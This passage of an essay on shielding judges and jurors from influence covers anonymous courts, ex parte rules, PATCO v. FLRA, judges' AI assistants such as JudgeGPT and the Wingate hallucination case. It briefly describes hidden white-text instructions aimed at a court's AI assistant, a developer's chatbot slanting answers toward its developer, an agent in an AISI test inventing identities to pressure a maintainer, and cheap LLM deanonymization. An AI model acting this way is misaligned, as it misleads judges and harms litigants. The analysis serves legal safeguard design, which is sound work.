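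A year after the amendment, the detailed rules were still a bill, so Mexico had little practice to learn from. Under the bill, the Judicial Administration Body, which manages the courts, would assess the risks and decide how to protect each judge. That body would know who the faceless judges were, as Peru's government did.

Anonymity is harder to achieve when judges are elected, because a judge who has campaigned for office has shown her name, and probably her photograph, to the people she may need to hide from. A court can then hide only which of its elected judges has a particular case. Like a random draw, this makes bribery more expensive, because a cartel would have to bribe every judge who might have the case. But threats cost much less than bribes, so the cartel could threaten all of those judges instead.

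### Anonymous juries in the United States

A federal court in New York seated the first fully anonymous American jury in 1977, for the trial of the heroin dealer Leroy "Nicky" Barnes, according to Mangat (2018), in *A Jury of Your [Redacted]*. An anonymous caller had threatened to kill a government witness, and another potential witness had died, reportedly murdered, though nobody had threatened the jurors. The judge withheld the jurors' names, addresses, religions and ethnic backgrounds, and an appeal court upheld his decision. Still, an acquaintance of the defendants ended up on the jury, and Barnes and a co-defendant tried to bribe this juror.

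Most federal appeal courts now apply a two-part test. The trial judge must have strong reason to believe that the jury needs protection, and must take reasonable precautions to limit any prejudice to the defendant. On the first part, judges generally consider:

- the defendant's involvement in organised crime
- his membership of a group able to harm jurors
- his past attempts to interfere with witnesses or the courts
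- the length of the sentence and the size of the fines he faces
- whether publicity could expose jurors to intimidation or harassment

Mangat criticises several of these factors. Most federal defendants face long sentences, so that factor excludes hardly anyone. Whether the defendant belongs to a criminal organisation may be what the jury has to decide, yet the judge has to form a view on it before hearing the evidence. Appeal courts also defer to trial judges on whether to use an anonymous jury, although one court rejected an anonymous jury for a police officer who had no link to organised crime and had never tried to harm jurors.

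Judges have also used anonymous juries where nobody seemed to be in physical danger. In the corruption trial of Edwin Edwards, a former governor of Louisiana, the judge was particularly worried about reporters, who had followed and contacted jurors in a related case. Minnesota requires a hearing and written findings before a judge can use an anonymous jury, while a New York appeal court held in 2017 that state law did not let judges withhold jurors' names.

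### Whether anonymity changes verdicts

Jurors who learn that the court is hiding their names may conclude that the defendant is dangerous. Judges try to prevent this by telling jurors that anonymity is meant to protect them from the media. In a 1998 experiment by Lynn Hazelwood and John Brigham, anonymous mock jurors returned about 15 percent more guilty verdicts, according to Mangat. Telling some of them that anonymity would protect them from outside harassment, and others that it was for their safety, did not significantly change the verdicts. Zamir and Engel report that anonymous juries in the same experiment also chose the harshest available punishment significantly more often.

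One experiment is weak evidence on such an important question. It also measured only the harm from anonymity. The mock jurors had nothing to fear from the defendant, so the experiment could not show whether anonymity helps frightened jurors convict when the evidence is strong. More convictions would be an improvement if jurors had been acquitting guilty people out of fear.

Anonymous jurors may also take less care because nobody can hold them accountable. Zamir and Engel cite an experiment in which mock jurors who expected to justify their decisions remembered the case better and were less influenced by the order of the evidence. Mangat therefore proposes that anonymous juries give reasons for their verdicts, which would restore some accountability without revealing names.

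King (1996), in *Nameless Justice*, proposes making juror anonymity routine in criminal trials, at least in cities. If every jury were anonymous, jurors would have no reason to infer anything about a particular defendant from their own anonymity. She also expects anonymous jurors to be less afraid, and so to answer lawyers' questions more honestly and deliberate better. Wertheim (1986), in *Anonymous Juries*, doubts that anonymity does much damage to the presumption of innocence and thinks other established practices threaten it more.

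### Challenging a judge without a name

A party that does not know who the judge is cannot ask her to recuse herself for owning shares in its rival. Pinochet's lawyers could complain about Lord Hoffmann's links with Amnesty only because they knew he had sat on the case. Zamir and Engel accept that anonymity makes a judge's conflicts of interest more dangerous, because outsiders cannot notice them and the main safeguard may be her own assurance that she has none.

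A court can tell the defendant's lawyer who the jurors are but not the defendant, as one did in a Nebraska case. The lawyer can then check public records, but she cannot ask her client whether he has a connection to a juror, such as having once fired the juror's brother.

An independent body could check for conflicts instead. Each party would give it a list of relatives, companies, witnesses and old disputes, and the body would compare the list with the judge's finances and career. This check would have found Lord Cottenham's canal shares. It might miss a friendship that the judge forgot to mention, and the body would hold a list of names that someone might want to steal. The body would also have to be independent of the government when the government is a party.

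Revealing a judge's or juror's name after the decision lets the loser raise a conflict of interest on appeal. One American court released jurors' names seven days after the verdict. But a juror who knows her name will be released may fear retaliation just as much, and a briber can promise to pay her later.

### What it costs to identify someone

Anonymity protects a judge only while identifying her costs more than it is worth, and AI has made some of that work much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real identities. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers from descriptions of these users and gave the descriptions to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), named the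 wrong person in 25 cases and otherwise mostly declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

These people were easier to find than most because they had not hidden their identities. Results were worse on harder material. The agent seemed to identify nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their research, though Lermen and colleagues could not fully verify the matches. They tested another method on linking the same person's accounts across film discussion groups, and it found only 2.8 percent of the matches when 99 percent of its guesses had to be right. They argue that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main change is in cost.

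They did not test jurors, who reveal far less in court than a forum user does in years of posts. But jurors may have to describe their work, family and neighbourhood. If an AI agent had only a 10 percent chance of identifying each of 12 jurors, independently of the others, it would have a 72 percent chance of identifying at least one, for less than $50 at those prices. One juror may be enough to block a unanimous verdict. A court could reduce the risk by taking jurors' answers in private and publishing only what the public needs.

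Writing style is another clue to a judge's identity. In *Using Algorithmic Attribution Techniques to Determine Authorship in Unsigned Judicial Opinions* (2013), which predates modern language models, William Li and colleagues trained a program on signed opinions of the US Supreme Court. It picked the right justice roughly four times in five, compared with one in nine for random guessing. Identifying a judge this way is easier than identifying a stranger, because there are few candidates and each has published a lot. Law clerks who draft opinions may make a judge's own style harder to detect.

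In the earlier bribery example, hiding the judge in a group of ten cut the value of a bribe from $500,000 to $50,000. If the party could identify her with 80 percent confidence, the value would rise to $400,000. But to identify her by her writing in time to bribe her, the party would need something she wrote in the case before the final judgment. Interim orders are therefore the greater risk, and a court could issue them on standard forms or have a clerk rewrite them. The final judgment would still help anyone who wanted revenge to identify her.

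### France's ban on profiling judges

A 2019 French law prohibits anyone from reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling could lead to pressure on judges or let litigants choose their court strategically.

The ban targets the kind of cheap AI research on a whole bench described earlier. It does not make French judges anonymous, since the parties still normally know who is hearing their case. Researchers who publish their results are easy to catch, but a party that does this research privately is hard to catch, especially if it operates abroad. A study like TRAC's of individual immigration judges would probably be illegal in France, even though such studies can reveal when a government is pressuring its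 judges.

### When the judge uses the party's AI system

Anonymity can still help when an AI system or its developer would have to identify a judge to influence them. A developer cannot easily offer a job to an evaluator whose name it doesn't know, and an AI system cannot tailor its arguments to a judge without finding that judge's past rulings. A company knows which evaluators work inside it, but a separate panel could read their evidence and decide anonymously.

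Anonymity does not protect a judge or juror from influence that reaches her without anyone looking for her. If she uses the developer's chatbot every day, it can influence her without knowing her name or profession. And if she asks it about the case, she may give the developer's system the information that the court is trying to hide.

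## Bans on private contact with the judge

Most judges are not anonymous, and a party that knows who is deciding its case could simply phone her. Legal systems therefore ban *ex parte* contact, from the Latin for "from one side". The definition in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015) has four elements:

- someone communicates
- the communication concerns a legal proceeding
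- it passes between that person and the judge, or court staff acting for her
- the other parties have no notice of it and take no part

An *ex parte* contact can come from someone who isn't a party, such as a neighbour who gives the judge an opinion of the defendant. The ban usually covers pending cases, which have begun, and impending ones, which the judge can reasonably foresee.

### Three reasons for the ban

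A judge may hear something false in private, with nobody there to correct it. The National Center for State Courts' *Ex Parte Communications* describes a New York case in which two people told a judge that a defendant had violated an order of protection. The judge did not disclose this to the parties, and he repeated the claims as fact at a pre-trial conference and again at sentencing.

Private contact also builds a relationship, even if nobody mentions the case. California's Supreme Court removed a judge who, among other misconduct, had social visits with two favoured lawyers on days they appeared in his court. The opposing lawyers could hardly respond to that friendship as they could have to an argument.

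Even harmless private contact with a judge damages trust, because outsiders cannot find out what the judge heard. The losing side will tend to assume the worst.

### Rule 2.9 and its exceptions

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, publishes a Model Code of Judicial Conduct. Under Rule 2.9, a judge may not "initiate, permit, or consider" *ex parte* communications about a pending or impending matter. Most states have adopted this rule or something close to it, according to Duncan (2017), in *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies*. Duncan, then a federal appeal judge, notes that the ABA's first attempt, in 1924, allowed only those exceptions that the law already provided for, and that many judges ignored it because it was so rigid. The current rule has five exceptions:

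- **Scheduling, administration and emergencies.** The contact must not address the substance of the case or give anyone an advantage, and the judge must promptly tell the other parties about it.
- **Legal experts.** The judge may get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert if she tells the parties in advance and lets them respond.
- **Colleagues and staff.** She may consult them, but must try to avoid learning facts that are not in the record, and must decide the case herself.
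- **Settlement talks.** She may meet each side separately if both agree.
- **Contacts that the law expressly allows.** Police, for example, apply for search warrants without telling the suspect.

Courts read "emergency" narrowly. Duncan describes a Florida judge who let a mother move out of state with her child, without hearing from the father, because she had to start a better-paid job. An appeal court held that this was not a true emergency. California abolished the exception that let judges consult legal experts privately, reasoning that such consultation is inconsistent with the adversarial system (*Cal. R. Ct. Canon 3*).

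Rule 2.9 also bans judges from investigating facts on their own, including online. One reason, according to the American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018), is that online information may be biased, misleading or false. The ban covers "adjudicative facts", such as who did what and why, but not legal research. A judge may therefore look for cases that neither side cited, as the ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* explains. The assumption seems to be that a judge can assess a legal source herself but needs the parties to test a factual claim.

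### Section 557(d)

Section 557(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act sets a similar rule for outsiders in formal agency hearings. Section 554(d) separately keeps an agency's own investigators away from its judges. Under 557(d), an "interested person" outside the agency may not make an *ex parte* communication "relevant to the merits" to anyone likely to help decide the case, or "knowingly cause" someone else to make one (*Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*). The officials may not start such contact either. An official who receives a prohibited communication must put it on the public record, and the agency can order the party responsible to explain why it should not lose its claim as a result.

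The ban begins no later than the official notice of a hearing, or earlier if the sender already knows a hearing is coming. People may ask for a status report, although Congress warned that such a request can be a subtle attempt to influence the result.

Section 557(d) covers communications from fewer people than Rule 2.9 does, because it leaves out members of the public who make a casual remark. But it may cover more topics, since a communication can be relevant to the merits without mentioning the case.

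Agencies have more freedom to allow private contact when they write general rules by the usual informal process. In 1977 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advised against a general ban on such contact, because a ban would slow rulemaking and might keep useful information from the agency. ACUS recommended putting written comments on the merits in a public file.

### *PATCO v. FLRA*

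In August 1981 the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), a union of US government employees, went on an illegal strike. The Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), a three-member agency, had to decide whether to revoke PATCO's right to represent the controllers. It revoked that right in October, and PATCO appealed to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

A day before oral argument, the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had investigated a contact between a labour leader and one of the FLRA's members, Applewhaite. The court ordered a special hearing before a judge from another agency, John Vittone. He found three contacts that troubled the court:

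- The FLRA's general counsel, who was prosecuting PATCO, was in Applewhaite's office when a staff lawyer came in to discuss a memo on penalties for striking unions. He stayed and asked general questions.
- The Secretary of Transportation phoned two members to ask for a quick decision. Applewhaite told him to file a written motion.
- Albert Shanker, the president of a teachers' union and a friend of Applewhaite's, invited him to dinner because he wanted to argue against a severe punishment. They spent most of the evening on other subjects, but in the last 10 or 15 minutes Shanker said that revocation would amount to "killing a union".

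The court held that improper contact makes an agency's decision voidable, not automatically void. It considered five questions to decide whether the contact had irrevocably tainted the process. The answers below are about the dinner.

| Question | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| How serious was the contact? | Short and improper, but without threats or promises |
| Could it have influenced the decision? | Vittone found no effect on the final vote |
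| Did the side that made the contact benefit? | No, PATCO lost |
| Was the other side unable to respond? | No, PATCO had made the same arguments openly |
| Would a new proceeding be useful? | No, it would be "a gesture of futility" |

The court let the decision stand, though it said Applewhaite should have ended the discussion when it turned to striking unions. He had done nothing wrong by accepting the invitation, since judges are allowed to keep their friends.

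Vittone could assess the dinner's influence only because the FLRA's members happened to have held their first formal conference on the case that same afternoon. Applewhaite had favoured revocation for one to three years. After the dinner, he spent more than two weeks looking for a milder penalty that the chairman would also accept. When that failed, he voted for revocation. Vittone concluded that any effect had been temporary, and Applewhaite denied there had been any.

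The finding seems less reassuring than the court suggested. If the dinner prompted Applewhaite to look for a compromise, a more flexible chairman might have agreed to one, and Shanker would then have changed the outcome. If Shanker had instead argued for revocation, Applewhaite's vote would have looked the same whether or not the dinner had influenced him.

The case also shows how private contact can damage trust. Another member, Frazier, talked to Applewhaite the next day and came away believing that Shanker had threatened to cut off Applewhaite's future work as an arbitrator. Vittone found that Shanker had made no threat, but the misunderstanding led to an FBI investigation and nearly two weeks of hearings.

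### Disclosure and its limits

A judge who accidentally receives an improper communication usually can't forget it, so Rule 2.9 requires her to tell the parties promptly what it contained and let them respond. Duncan once shared a lift with three lawyers who were discussing what her panel might ask them that day. She announced this at the start of the hearing and asked whether anyone was concerned.

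Disclosure also works on a larger scale. In 2017, before Duncan's court heard a challenge to President Trump's travel ban, an advocacy group sent each judge thousands of emails in support of the ban. The court's technical staff built a filter, and the clerk notified all the parties.

According to the legal blog Abusive Discretion, New York's ethics committee advised that a judge must report letters about disputed facts or the merits of a case, but not letters she has not read. A judge can therefore protect herself by having someone else open her mail.

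Disclosure can work even if the judge doesn't notice that a communication is false or slanted. She only needs to recognize that it bears on the case and report it, and the other side will look for the errors. But if she misses the connection, or has forgotten the conversation by the time the case arrives, the other side won't know there is anything to answer. Her report may also be inadequate. She can forward an email in full, but her account of a long dinner conversation will be incomplete, and may omit the remark that influenced her most.

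### Evidence on frequency and influence

There seems to be no systematic count of *ex parte* contacts with judges. Duncan thought in 2017 that they were increasing, particularly because of social media, but offered no figures. Disciplinary cases show that judges sometimes start these contacts themselves. The National Center for State Courts' short list of cases includes one judge who phoned the president of a company that was a party and another who asked a prosecutor to draft the sentencing order in a death-penalty case. But such a list includes only contacts that somebody discovered and reported, which are probably a small and unusual share of the total.

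There is even less evidence on whether private contact influences judges. Vittone's inquiry is unusually detailed, but it covers only one decision. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that a one-sided conversation can change people's views, but the participants were not judges. The main argument for the ban is therefore that it restricts parties very little, since they can nearly always make the same argument in a filing that the other side can read.

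### Three contacts with an AI system

An AI developer might be defending a lawsuit over whether its chatbot counts as a "product", which would make the developer liable for defects even if it had been careful. The chatbot could influence the judge in three ways. It could email her about the case. It could give her a slanted answer when she is preparing a lecture and asks how the law treats software. Or it could have shaped her general views over years of daily use.

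| Element | Email about the case | Slanted answer | Years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A communication | Yes | Yes | Thousands, none of them decisive |
| About a pending matter | Yes | Not openly | No, the case did not exist |
| To the judge deciding it | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Without the other side | Yes | Yes | There was no other side yet |

**The email** meets all four elements. Rule 2.9 bars the judge from considering it even though software sent it, because the rule also covers "other communications" that she receives outside the parties' presence. Section 557(d) would fit less well in an agency case, because if the system wrote on its own initiative, the developer did not knowingly cause the message, and the system may not be a "person". The practical problem is volume. An AI system could send thousands of emails, each worded differently and from an invented sender, which would be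 harder to filter than similar ones. The agent in AISI's test invented identities in much the same way to press a software maintainer. A court could respond by accepting messages about cases only through its filing system.

**The slanted answer** does not meet the requirement that the communication concern a pending matter, even if a chatbot's answer counts as an outside communication, which is debatable. The judge asked about software law in general, and the chatbot did not mention the lawsuit. The ban on independent research does not cover the answer either, because it applies to facts and she was researching law. The phrase "relevant to the merits" in section 557(d) comes closer to covering it. At the dinner, Shanker and Applewhaite talked partly about how New York and Pennsylvania handled public employees' strikes, and the court still treated that part of the conversation as relevant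 to PATCO's case. But Shanker acted knowingly, whereas a chatbot's slant could come from its training without anyone intending it.

Disclosure could still work here if the judge keeps her chat history. When she receives the case, a clerk could search the history for related questions and give both sides her questions and the chatbot's answers.

A judge's years of using an AI system meet almost none of the elements of a banned private contact. No single message would be worth disclosing, and the other side could not rebut a thousand conversations unrelated to the case. The law has also never tried to isolate judges from ordinary life. In *PATCO*, the court quoted an older opinion that a judge must "be a part of his day and generation".

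### Whether another kind of rule would work better

A rule could instead forbid a judge to sit if contact with a party has changed her views. Courts already consider the effect of such contact when they choose a remedy, as in *PATCO*, but they rarely have a record of what the judge thought beforehand. Statistics would not help much either. If judges who used the chatbot ruled for its developer 60 percent of the time, and other judges 50 percent, a researcher would need nearly 400 rulings from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few developers will have that many cases before one court. Even a clear result would be an average, and would not show whether the chatbot had changed a particular judge's views.

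Exposure is easier to measure. A rule based on exposure would depend on how much contact the judge had with the party's system, whatever they discussed. Such a rule has some precedent. The Illinois code, published by the Illinois Judicial Inquiry Board, disqualifies a judge who has personal knowledge of disputed facts, however she acquired it. Duncan also cites advice that judges may need to disclose "current and frequent communication" with someone who appears before them.

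An exposure rule could require a judge to stop using a party's system once she is assigned the case, and to disclose how much she had used it before. The rule would apply whether or not she noticed a slant or anyone intended one. However, if she disclosed that she had used the chatbot daily for three years, the other side could ask her to withdraw but could not correct whatever she had already absorbed.

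An exposure rule would also be a poor replacement for the present ban, because even one email, which is very little exposure, is something a judge should not consider. It would probably be better to keep the ban on messages and add an exposure rule that applies while a case is pending.

Neither rule suits an evaluator who has to talk to the system to test it. ACUS's approach to rulemaking fits her position better. She could record every conversation and have a colleague who has not used the system read the transcripts for anything she missed.

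## Judges' own AI assistants

A ban on private contact can stop a party's chatbot from writing to the judge, but some judges now use AI assistants themselves. These can summarise the briefs, search for precedents and draft parts of the opinion. Nobody knows how common this is. A 2026 survey went to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. If half of those 112 used AI, the share among all 502 could be from 11 to 89 percent, depending on how many of the judges who didn't reply used it.

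### How an assistant differs from a law clerk

Judges have long relied on law clerks, usually young lawyers, to read the court papers first and write drafts. Few people think a judge gives up her independence by having a clerk, so a natural defense of an AI assistant is that it is a faster clerk.

A court knows a lot about its clerks. The judge interviews and chooses them, and ethics rules bind them. She can keep a clerk off any case that involves the clerk's family, investments or next employer. An AI assistant usually comes from a company the judge had no part in choosing. It has no investments of its own, but its developer may have a large stake in the case.

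A clerk also works for only one judge or a few, so a clerk with odd views can affect only those judges' cases. If a whole court uses the same AI assistant, any slant in it influences all the judges.

Clerks are also an imperfect standard, because they are often inexperienced and a judge may have hired one for their shared politics. Still, if a clerk keeps leaving out one side's best argument, the judge can ask why and find another.

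### Where an assistant can steer a decision

JudgeGPT is a chatbot for trial judges in Pakistan, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes its design in enough detail to show where an assistant could influence a ruling.

1. **Hidden instructions.** The model receives a set of instructions that the judge can't see or edit. JudgeGPT's instructions tell it to help a Pakistani judge and to cite only the cases it has been given. A supplier could add a line about which authorities to prefer, and the judge would not know.
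2. **Retrieval.** A search program looks through 129,235 opinions and statutes, split into passages of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), and gives the model the ten best matches. The program matches keywords, so a judge who types a phrase from the plaintiff's brief will tend to get cases that use the same phrase. The model never receives the passage ranked eleventh.
3. **Summary.** A one-page summary of a 40-page brief leaves out most of it. The judge can check whether the page is accurate, but to find out what is missing she has to read the brief.
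4. **First draft.** People tend to stay close to the first figure or answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A judge who would have awarded $50,000 might cut a draft award of $90,000 to $70,000 and feel that she had been strict. Rejecting the draft's conclusion also means writing a new opinion, whereas accepting it takes no work.

JudgeGPT's answers have footnotes that open the retrieved passages, so a judge can catch an invented case. The footnotes don't help her find a real case that the search missed.

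Small losses at each step add up. If a party's best argument has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of the three steps (retrieval, summary and drafting), it has about a 73 percent chance of surviving all of them.

A judge with enough time could read everything and treat the assistant as a second opinion. The judges in the Pakistani study decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on research and writing, or about 37 minutes a case.

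### The JudgeGPT trial

Mehmood and his co-authors built JudgeGPT with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy and then tested it on 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges. They assigned the judges at random to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course on using it for judicial work
- 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- 182 got only the general course

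The course on JudgeGPT raised judges' use of the tool to about four times that of judges who had access but took the general course.

Districts with more judges in the first group also resolved more cases. The estimated gain at the median level of exposure was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly. A GPT model compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment began, and its choices suggested that quality rose a little. Because a GPT model may be biased when grading opinions that another GPT model helped write, the researchers also asked two Pakistani lawyers to compare opinions without knowing which was which. The lawyers' combined assessment matched the model's choice 70.6 percent of the time, and the two lawyers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

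These results cover output, appeals and writing, but they don't show whether JudgeGPT changed who won. The appeal rate is a weak substitute, because a losing party appeals if it thinks it can win, and a well-written opinion may discourage an appeal even if it is wrong. The researchers found little change in the language used about gender and religion in opinions, but an assistant could favour landlords or the government without changing that language.

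A researcher could use the same random assignment to help answer the question, by comparing how often the government won before judges with and without JudgeGPT. If the tool made judges more likely to rule for the government in some cases and less likely in others, the effects might cancel out in the averages, so it would also be useful to test judges on mock cases, where no real litigant is at risk. Half the judges could get a version of the tool that leaves out one important precedent.

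The course on JudgeGPT steered judges toward using it to improve and summarise text, and away from asking it open-ended legal questions. Mehmood and colleagues regard this as safer, because answers to legal questions are harder to verify and the model may invent things. That is a good reason to prefer using it to polish sentences, but I'm less sure about summaries, since an omission is harder to notice than an invented case.

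### Assistants that a better advocate can sway

An assistant that reads the briefs is exposed to the parties' arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how much an advocate's quality affects a model's ruling. It uses 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge dissented in each appeal, which suggests that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

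Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups, some using the same models, acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The judges made about 24,000 rulings. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so it would win about half the time if its skill made no difference.

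Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of wins for each advocate and *n* is the number of cases between them. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100 and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. The scale runs from 0, where the advocate makes no difference, to 0.5, where one advocate always wins.

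Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 71 percent of cases, depending on the judge. For the most unequal pair, it was between 63 and just over 90 percent. At their higher reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Pro ruled for the stronger advocate of that pair about two-thirds of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about three-quarters. DeepSeek's chat model did so about 90 percent of the time.

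A good judge should also be persuadable, because a better advocate may find a better argument. The study has no human judges for comparison, and the cases have no agreed right answer, so it can't show how much persuadability is too much. A low score isn't always a good sign either, because a judge that chose at random would score about zero. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some of the models that seemed hard to persuade could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

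An assistant only advises, so its effect on the result depends on how often the judge follows it. For example, an assistant might recommend the better-argued side in 75 percent of close cases. If the judge follows it in 60 percent of those cases and otherwise rules for each side equally often, the better-argued side wins 65 percent of them (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5).

If the court uses a commercial assistant, a party could also buy access to the same model, ask it to decide the case, and rewrite the brief until the model rules in the party's favour. At 10 cents a run, 1,000 attempts would cost $100. With human judges, a law firm can hire former judges for a practice hearing, but it can't test its brief on the judge's own clerk. A dishonest party could even hide instructions to the assistant in its brief as white text on a white page. A court can defeat this by scanning the printed page, but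 a brief written to suit the assistant without hidden text looks like any other good brief.

### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

In 2025 Mississippi restricted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in its public schools and universities. A group of teachers, students, parents and organisations challenged the law, House Bill 1193, in federal court. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate issued an order that temporarily blocked it.

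*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the order's errors. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants nobody had sued. It attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who are not in the record. It claimed, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

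The state pointed out errors two days later. Wingate's court removed the order from the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. The court refused to restore the original and called the errors "clerical", according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). The ABA Journal reported his response to requests for an explanation in the headline *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*.

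In August 2025 Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction against the law. It incorporated the corrected order by reference, according to passages of the appeal court's opinion quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July.

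Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate on 6 October about the errors. Wingate (2025) replied through the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket". The court had published an early draft by mistake, before anyone had done the usual checks. He said a second clerk would now review every draft before he saw it, and his staff would print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft.

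Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had the same problem as Wingate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) describes an opinion he withdrew after an intern used AI.

Mississippi appealed against the injunction and asked for a new judge (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). Before the hearing, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, told the lawyers to be ready to discuss that request "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court" (MyJoyOnline, *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*). At the hearing on 31 August 2026, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

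On 22 October the panel cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different district judge. Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only its last paragraph, which contains the result, so all three agreed to reassign the case. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional. It might have cancelled the injunction even without the AI errors, because the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent.

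The circuit has two tests for reassigning a case, and the panel found that the facts met both. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the reasoning on the first, which has three factors:

- **The judge's difficulty in changing his mind.** After such an embarrassment, he might be tempted to prove that his first view was right all along.
- **Public esteem for the courts.** The panel thought it would suffer if he decided the case again on entirely different facts and law.
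- **Waste.** A new judge would have to start again, but the earlier proceedings were already wasted.

The first factor resembles the worry about the former prosecutor in *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, and it would apply equally if a clerk had invented the parties. The panel didn't have to find out how much Perplexity had influenced the ruling, which would have been very difficult.

The opinion did not sanction Wingate, although Robinson notes that lawyers who file invented citations can face fines. The plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and the law would come back into force seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused the request (an Associated Press story in Boston 25 News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal*).

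Nobody has suggested that Perplexity had a stake in the case, so this is evidence of careless reliance, not of a party influencing the judge. It also suggests which errors people catch. The state found the false plaintiffs within two days because it knew who was suing it. The false citation survived a correction, a press report and a second ruling before the appeal judges took it up 13 months later. If Perplexity had instead left out the state's best precedent, the order would have looked normal.

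### Current guidance and Rule 2.9

Under most guidance, judges should check what the AI produces and make the decision themselves. The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance to this effect in July 2025. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges who use JudgeGPT to verify its references and keep a human in control.

The Fifth Circuit repeated the point in February 2026, in a Texas election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes Judge Edith Jones's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", a phrase she took from Grassley. The trial judge, Xavier Rodriguez, had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI in an election case, though Jones acknowledged that it might not have been this one. Legal Tech Monitor's *A curious footnote misses the point on judicial use of AI* (2026) replied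 that the source she cited showed him using AI responsibly. Other judges may have concluded that it is safer not to talk about their AI tools.

It is less clear how Rule 2.9, the American rule on private contact, applies to an assistant's output. The rule predates these tools and can be read in at least three ways.

| The assistant counts as | What the rule would require |
|---|---|
| A research tool, like a legal database | Nothing for questions of law, but the judge may not use it to investigate the facts |
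| Court staff | She may consult it, but must try to avoid facts outside the record and must decide the case herself |
| An outside legal expert | It must be disinterested, and she must tell the parties in advance and let them respond |

How to classify a judge's AI assistant depends on what she uses it for. A judge who asks for a list of cases on a point of law is doing research. If she asks for a summary of the briefs, she is giving the assistant a clerk's work. If she asks who should win, she is seeking advice from outside the court, and the parties should probably hear about it. An assistant that searches the web also risks adding facts about the dispute to an answer about the law.

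If the assistant's developer is a party, a court should treat the assistant's output about that case as contact from the party, even if no one at the company knew that the judge was using it. The developer is not a disinterested expert, and no court would let a party's employee work as the judge's clerk. Even a neutral database would be a problem if a party could change its search results.

### When the party supplies the judge's tool

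In the lawsuit over whether a chatbot counts as a "product", the judge might use an AI assistant that runs on a model from the chatbot's developer to summarise both sides' briefs. The assistant may have learned in training to describe the developer's products in the developer's own terms, and it may favour a brief that the same model helped to write.

Information could also pass from the judge to the developer. Suppose the judge asks her assistant for a draft that rejects the developer's main defence. If the developer can read her request, it can offer the plaintiff a settlement before he knows how strong his position is. A contract can forbid the developer to look, but the judge would have to trust one of the parties to obey it.

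**Disclosure** would be an easy first step. The judge could tell both sides which assistant she uses and for what, so that they can object before she relies on it. But neither side can correct a summary it hasn't seen, so she could also send them the assistant's summary and give each a page to say what it left out. The parties are best able to spot omissions, and sharing the summary before she forms a view would reveal little of her thinking. It would add only two pages to her reading.

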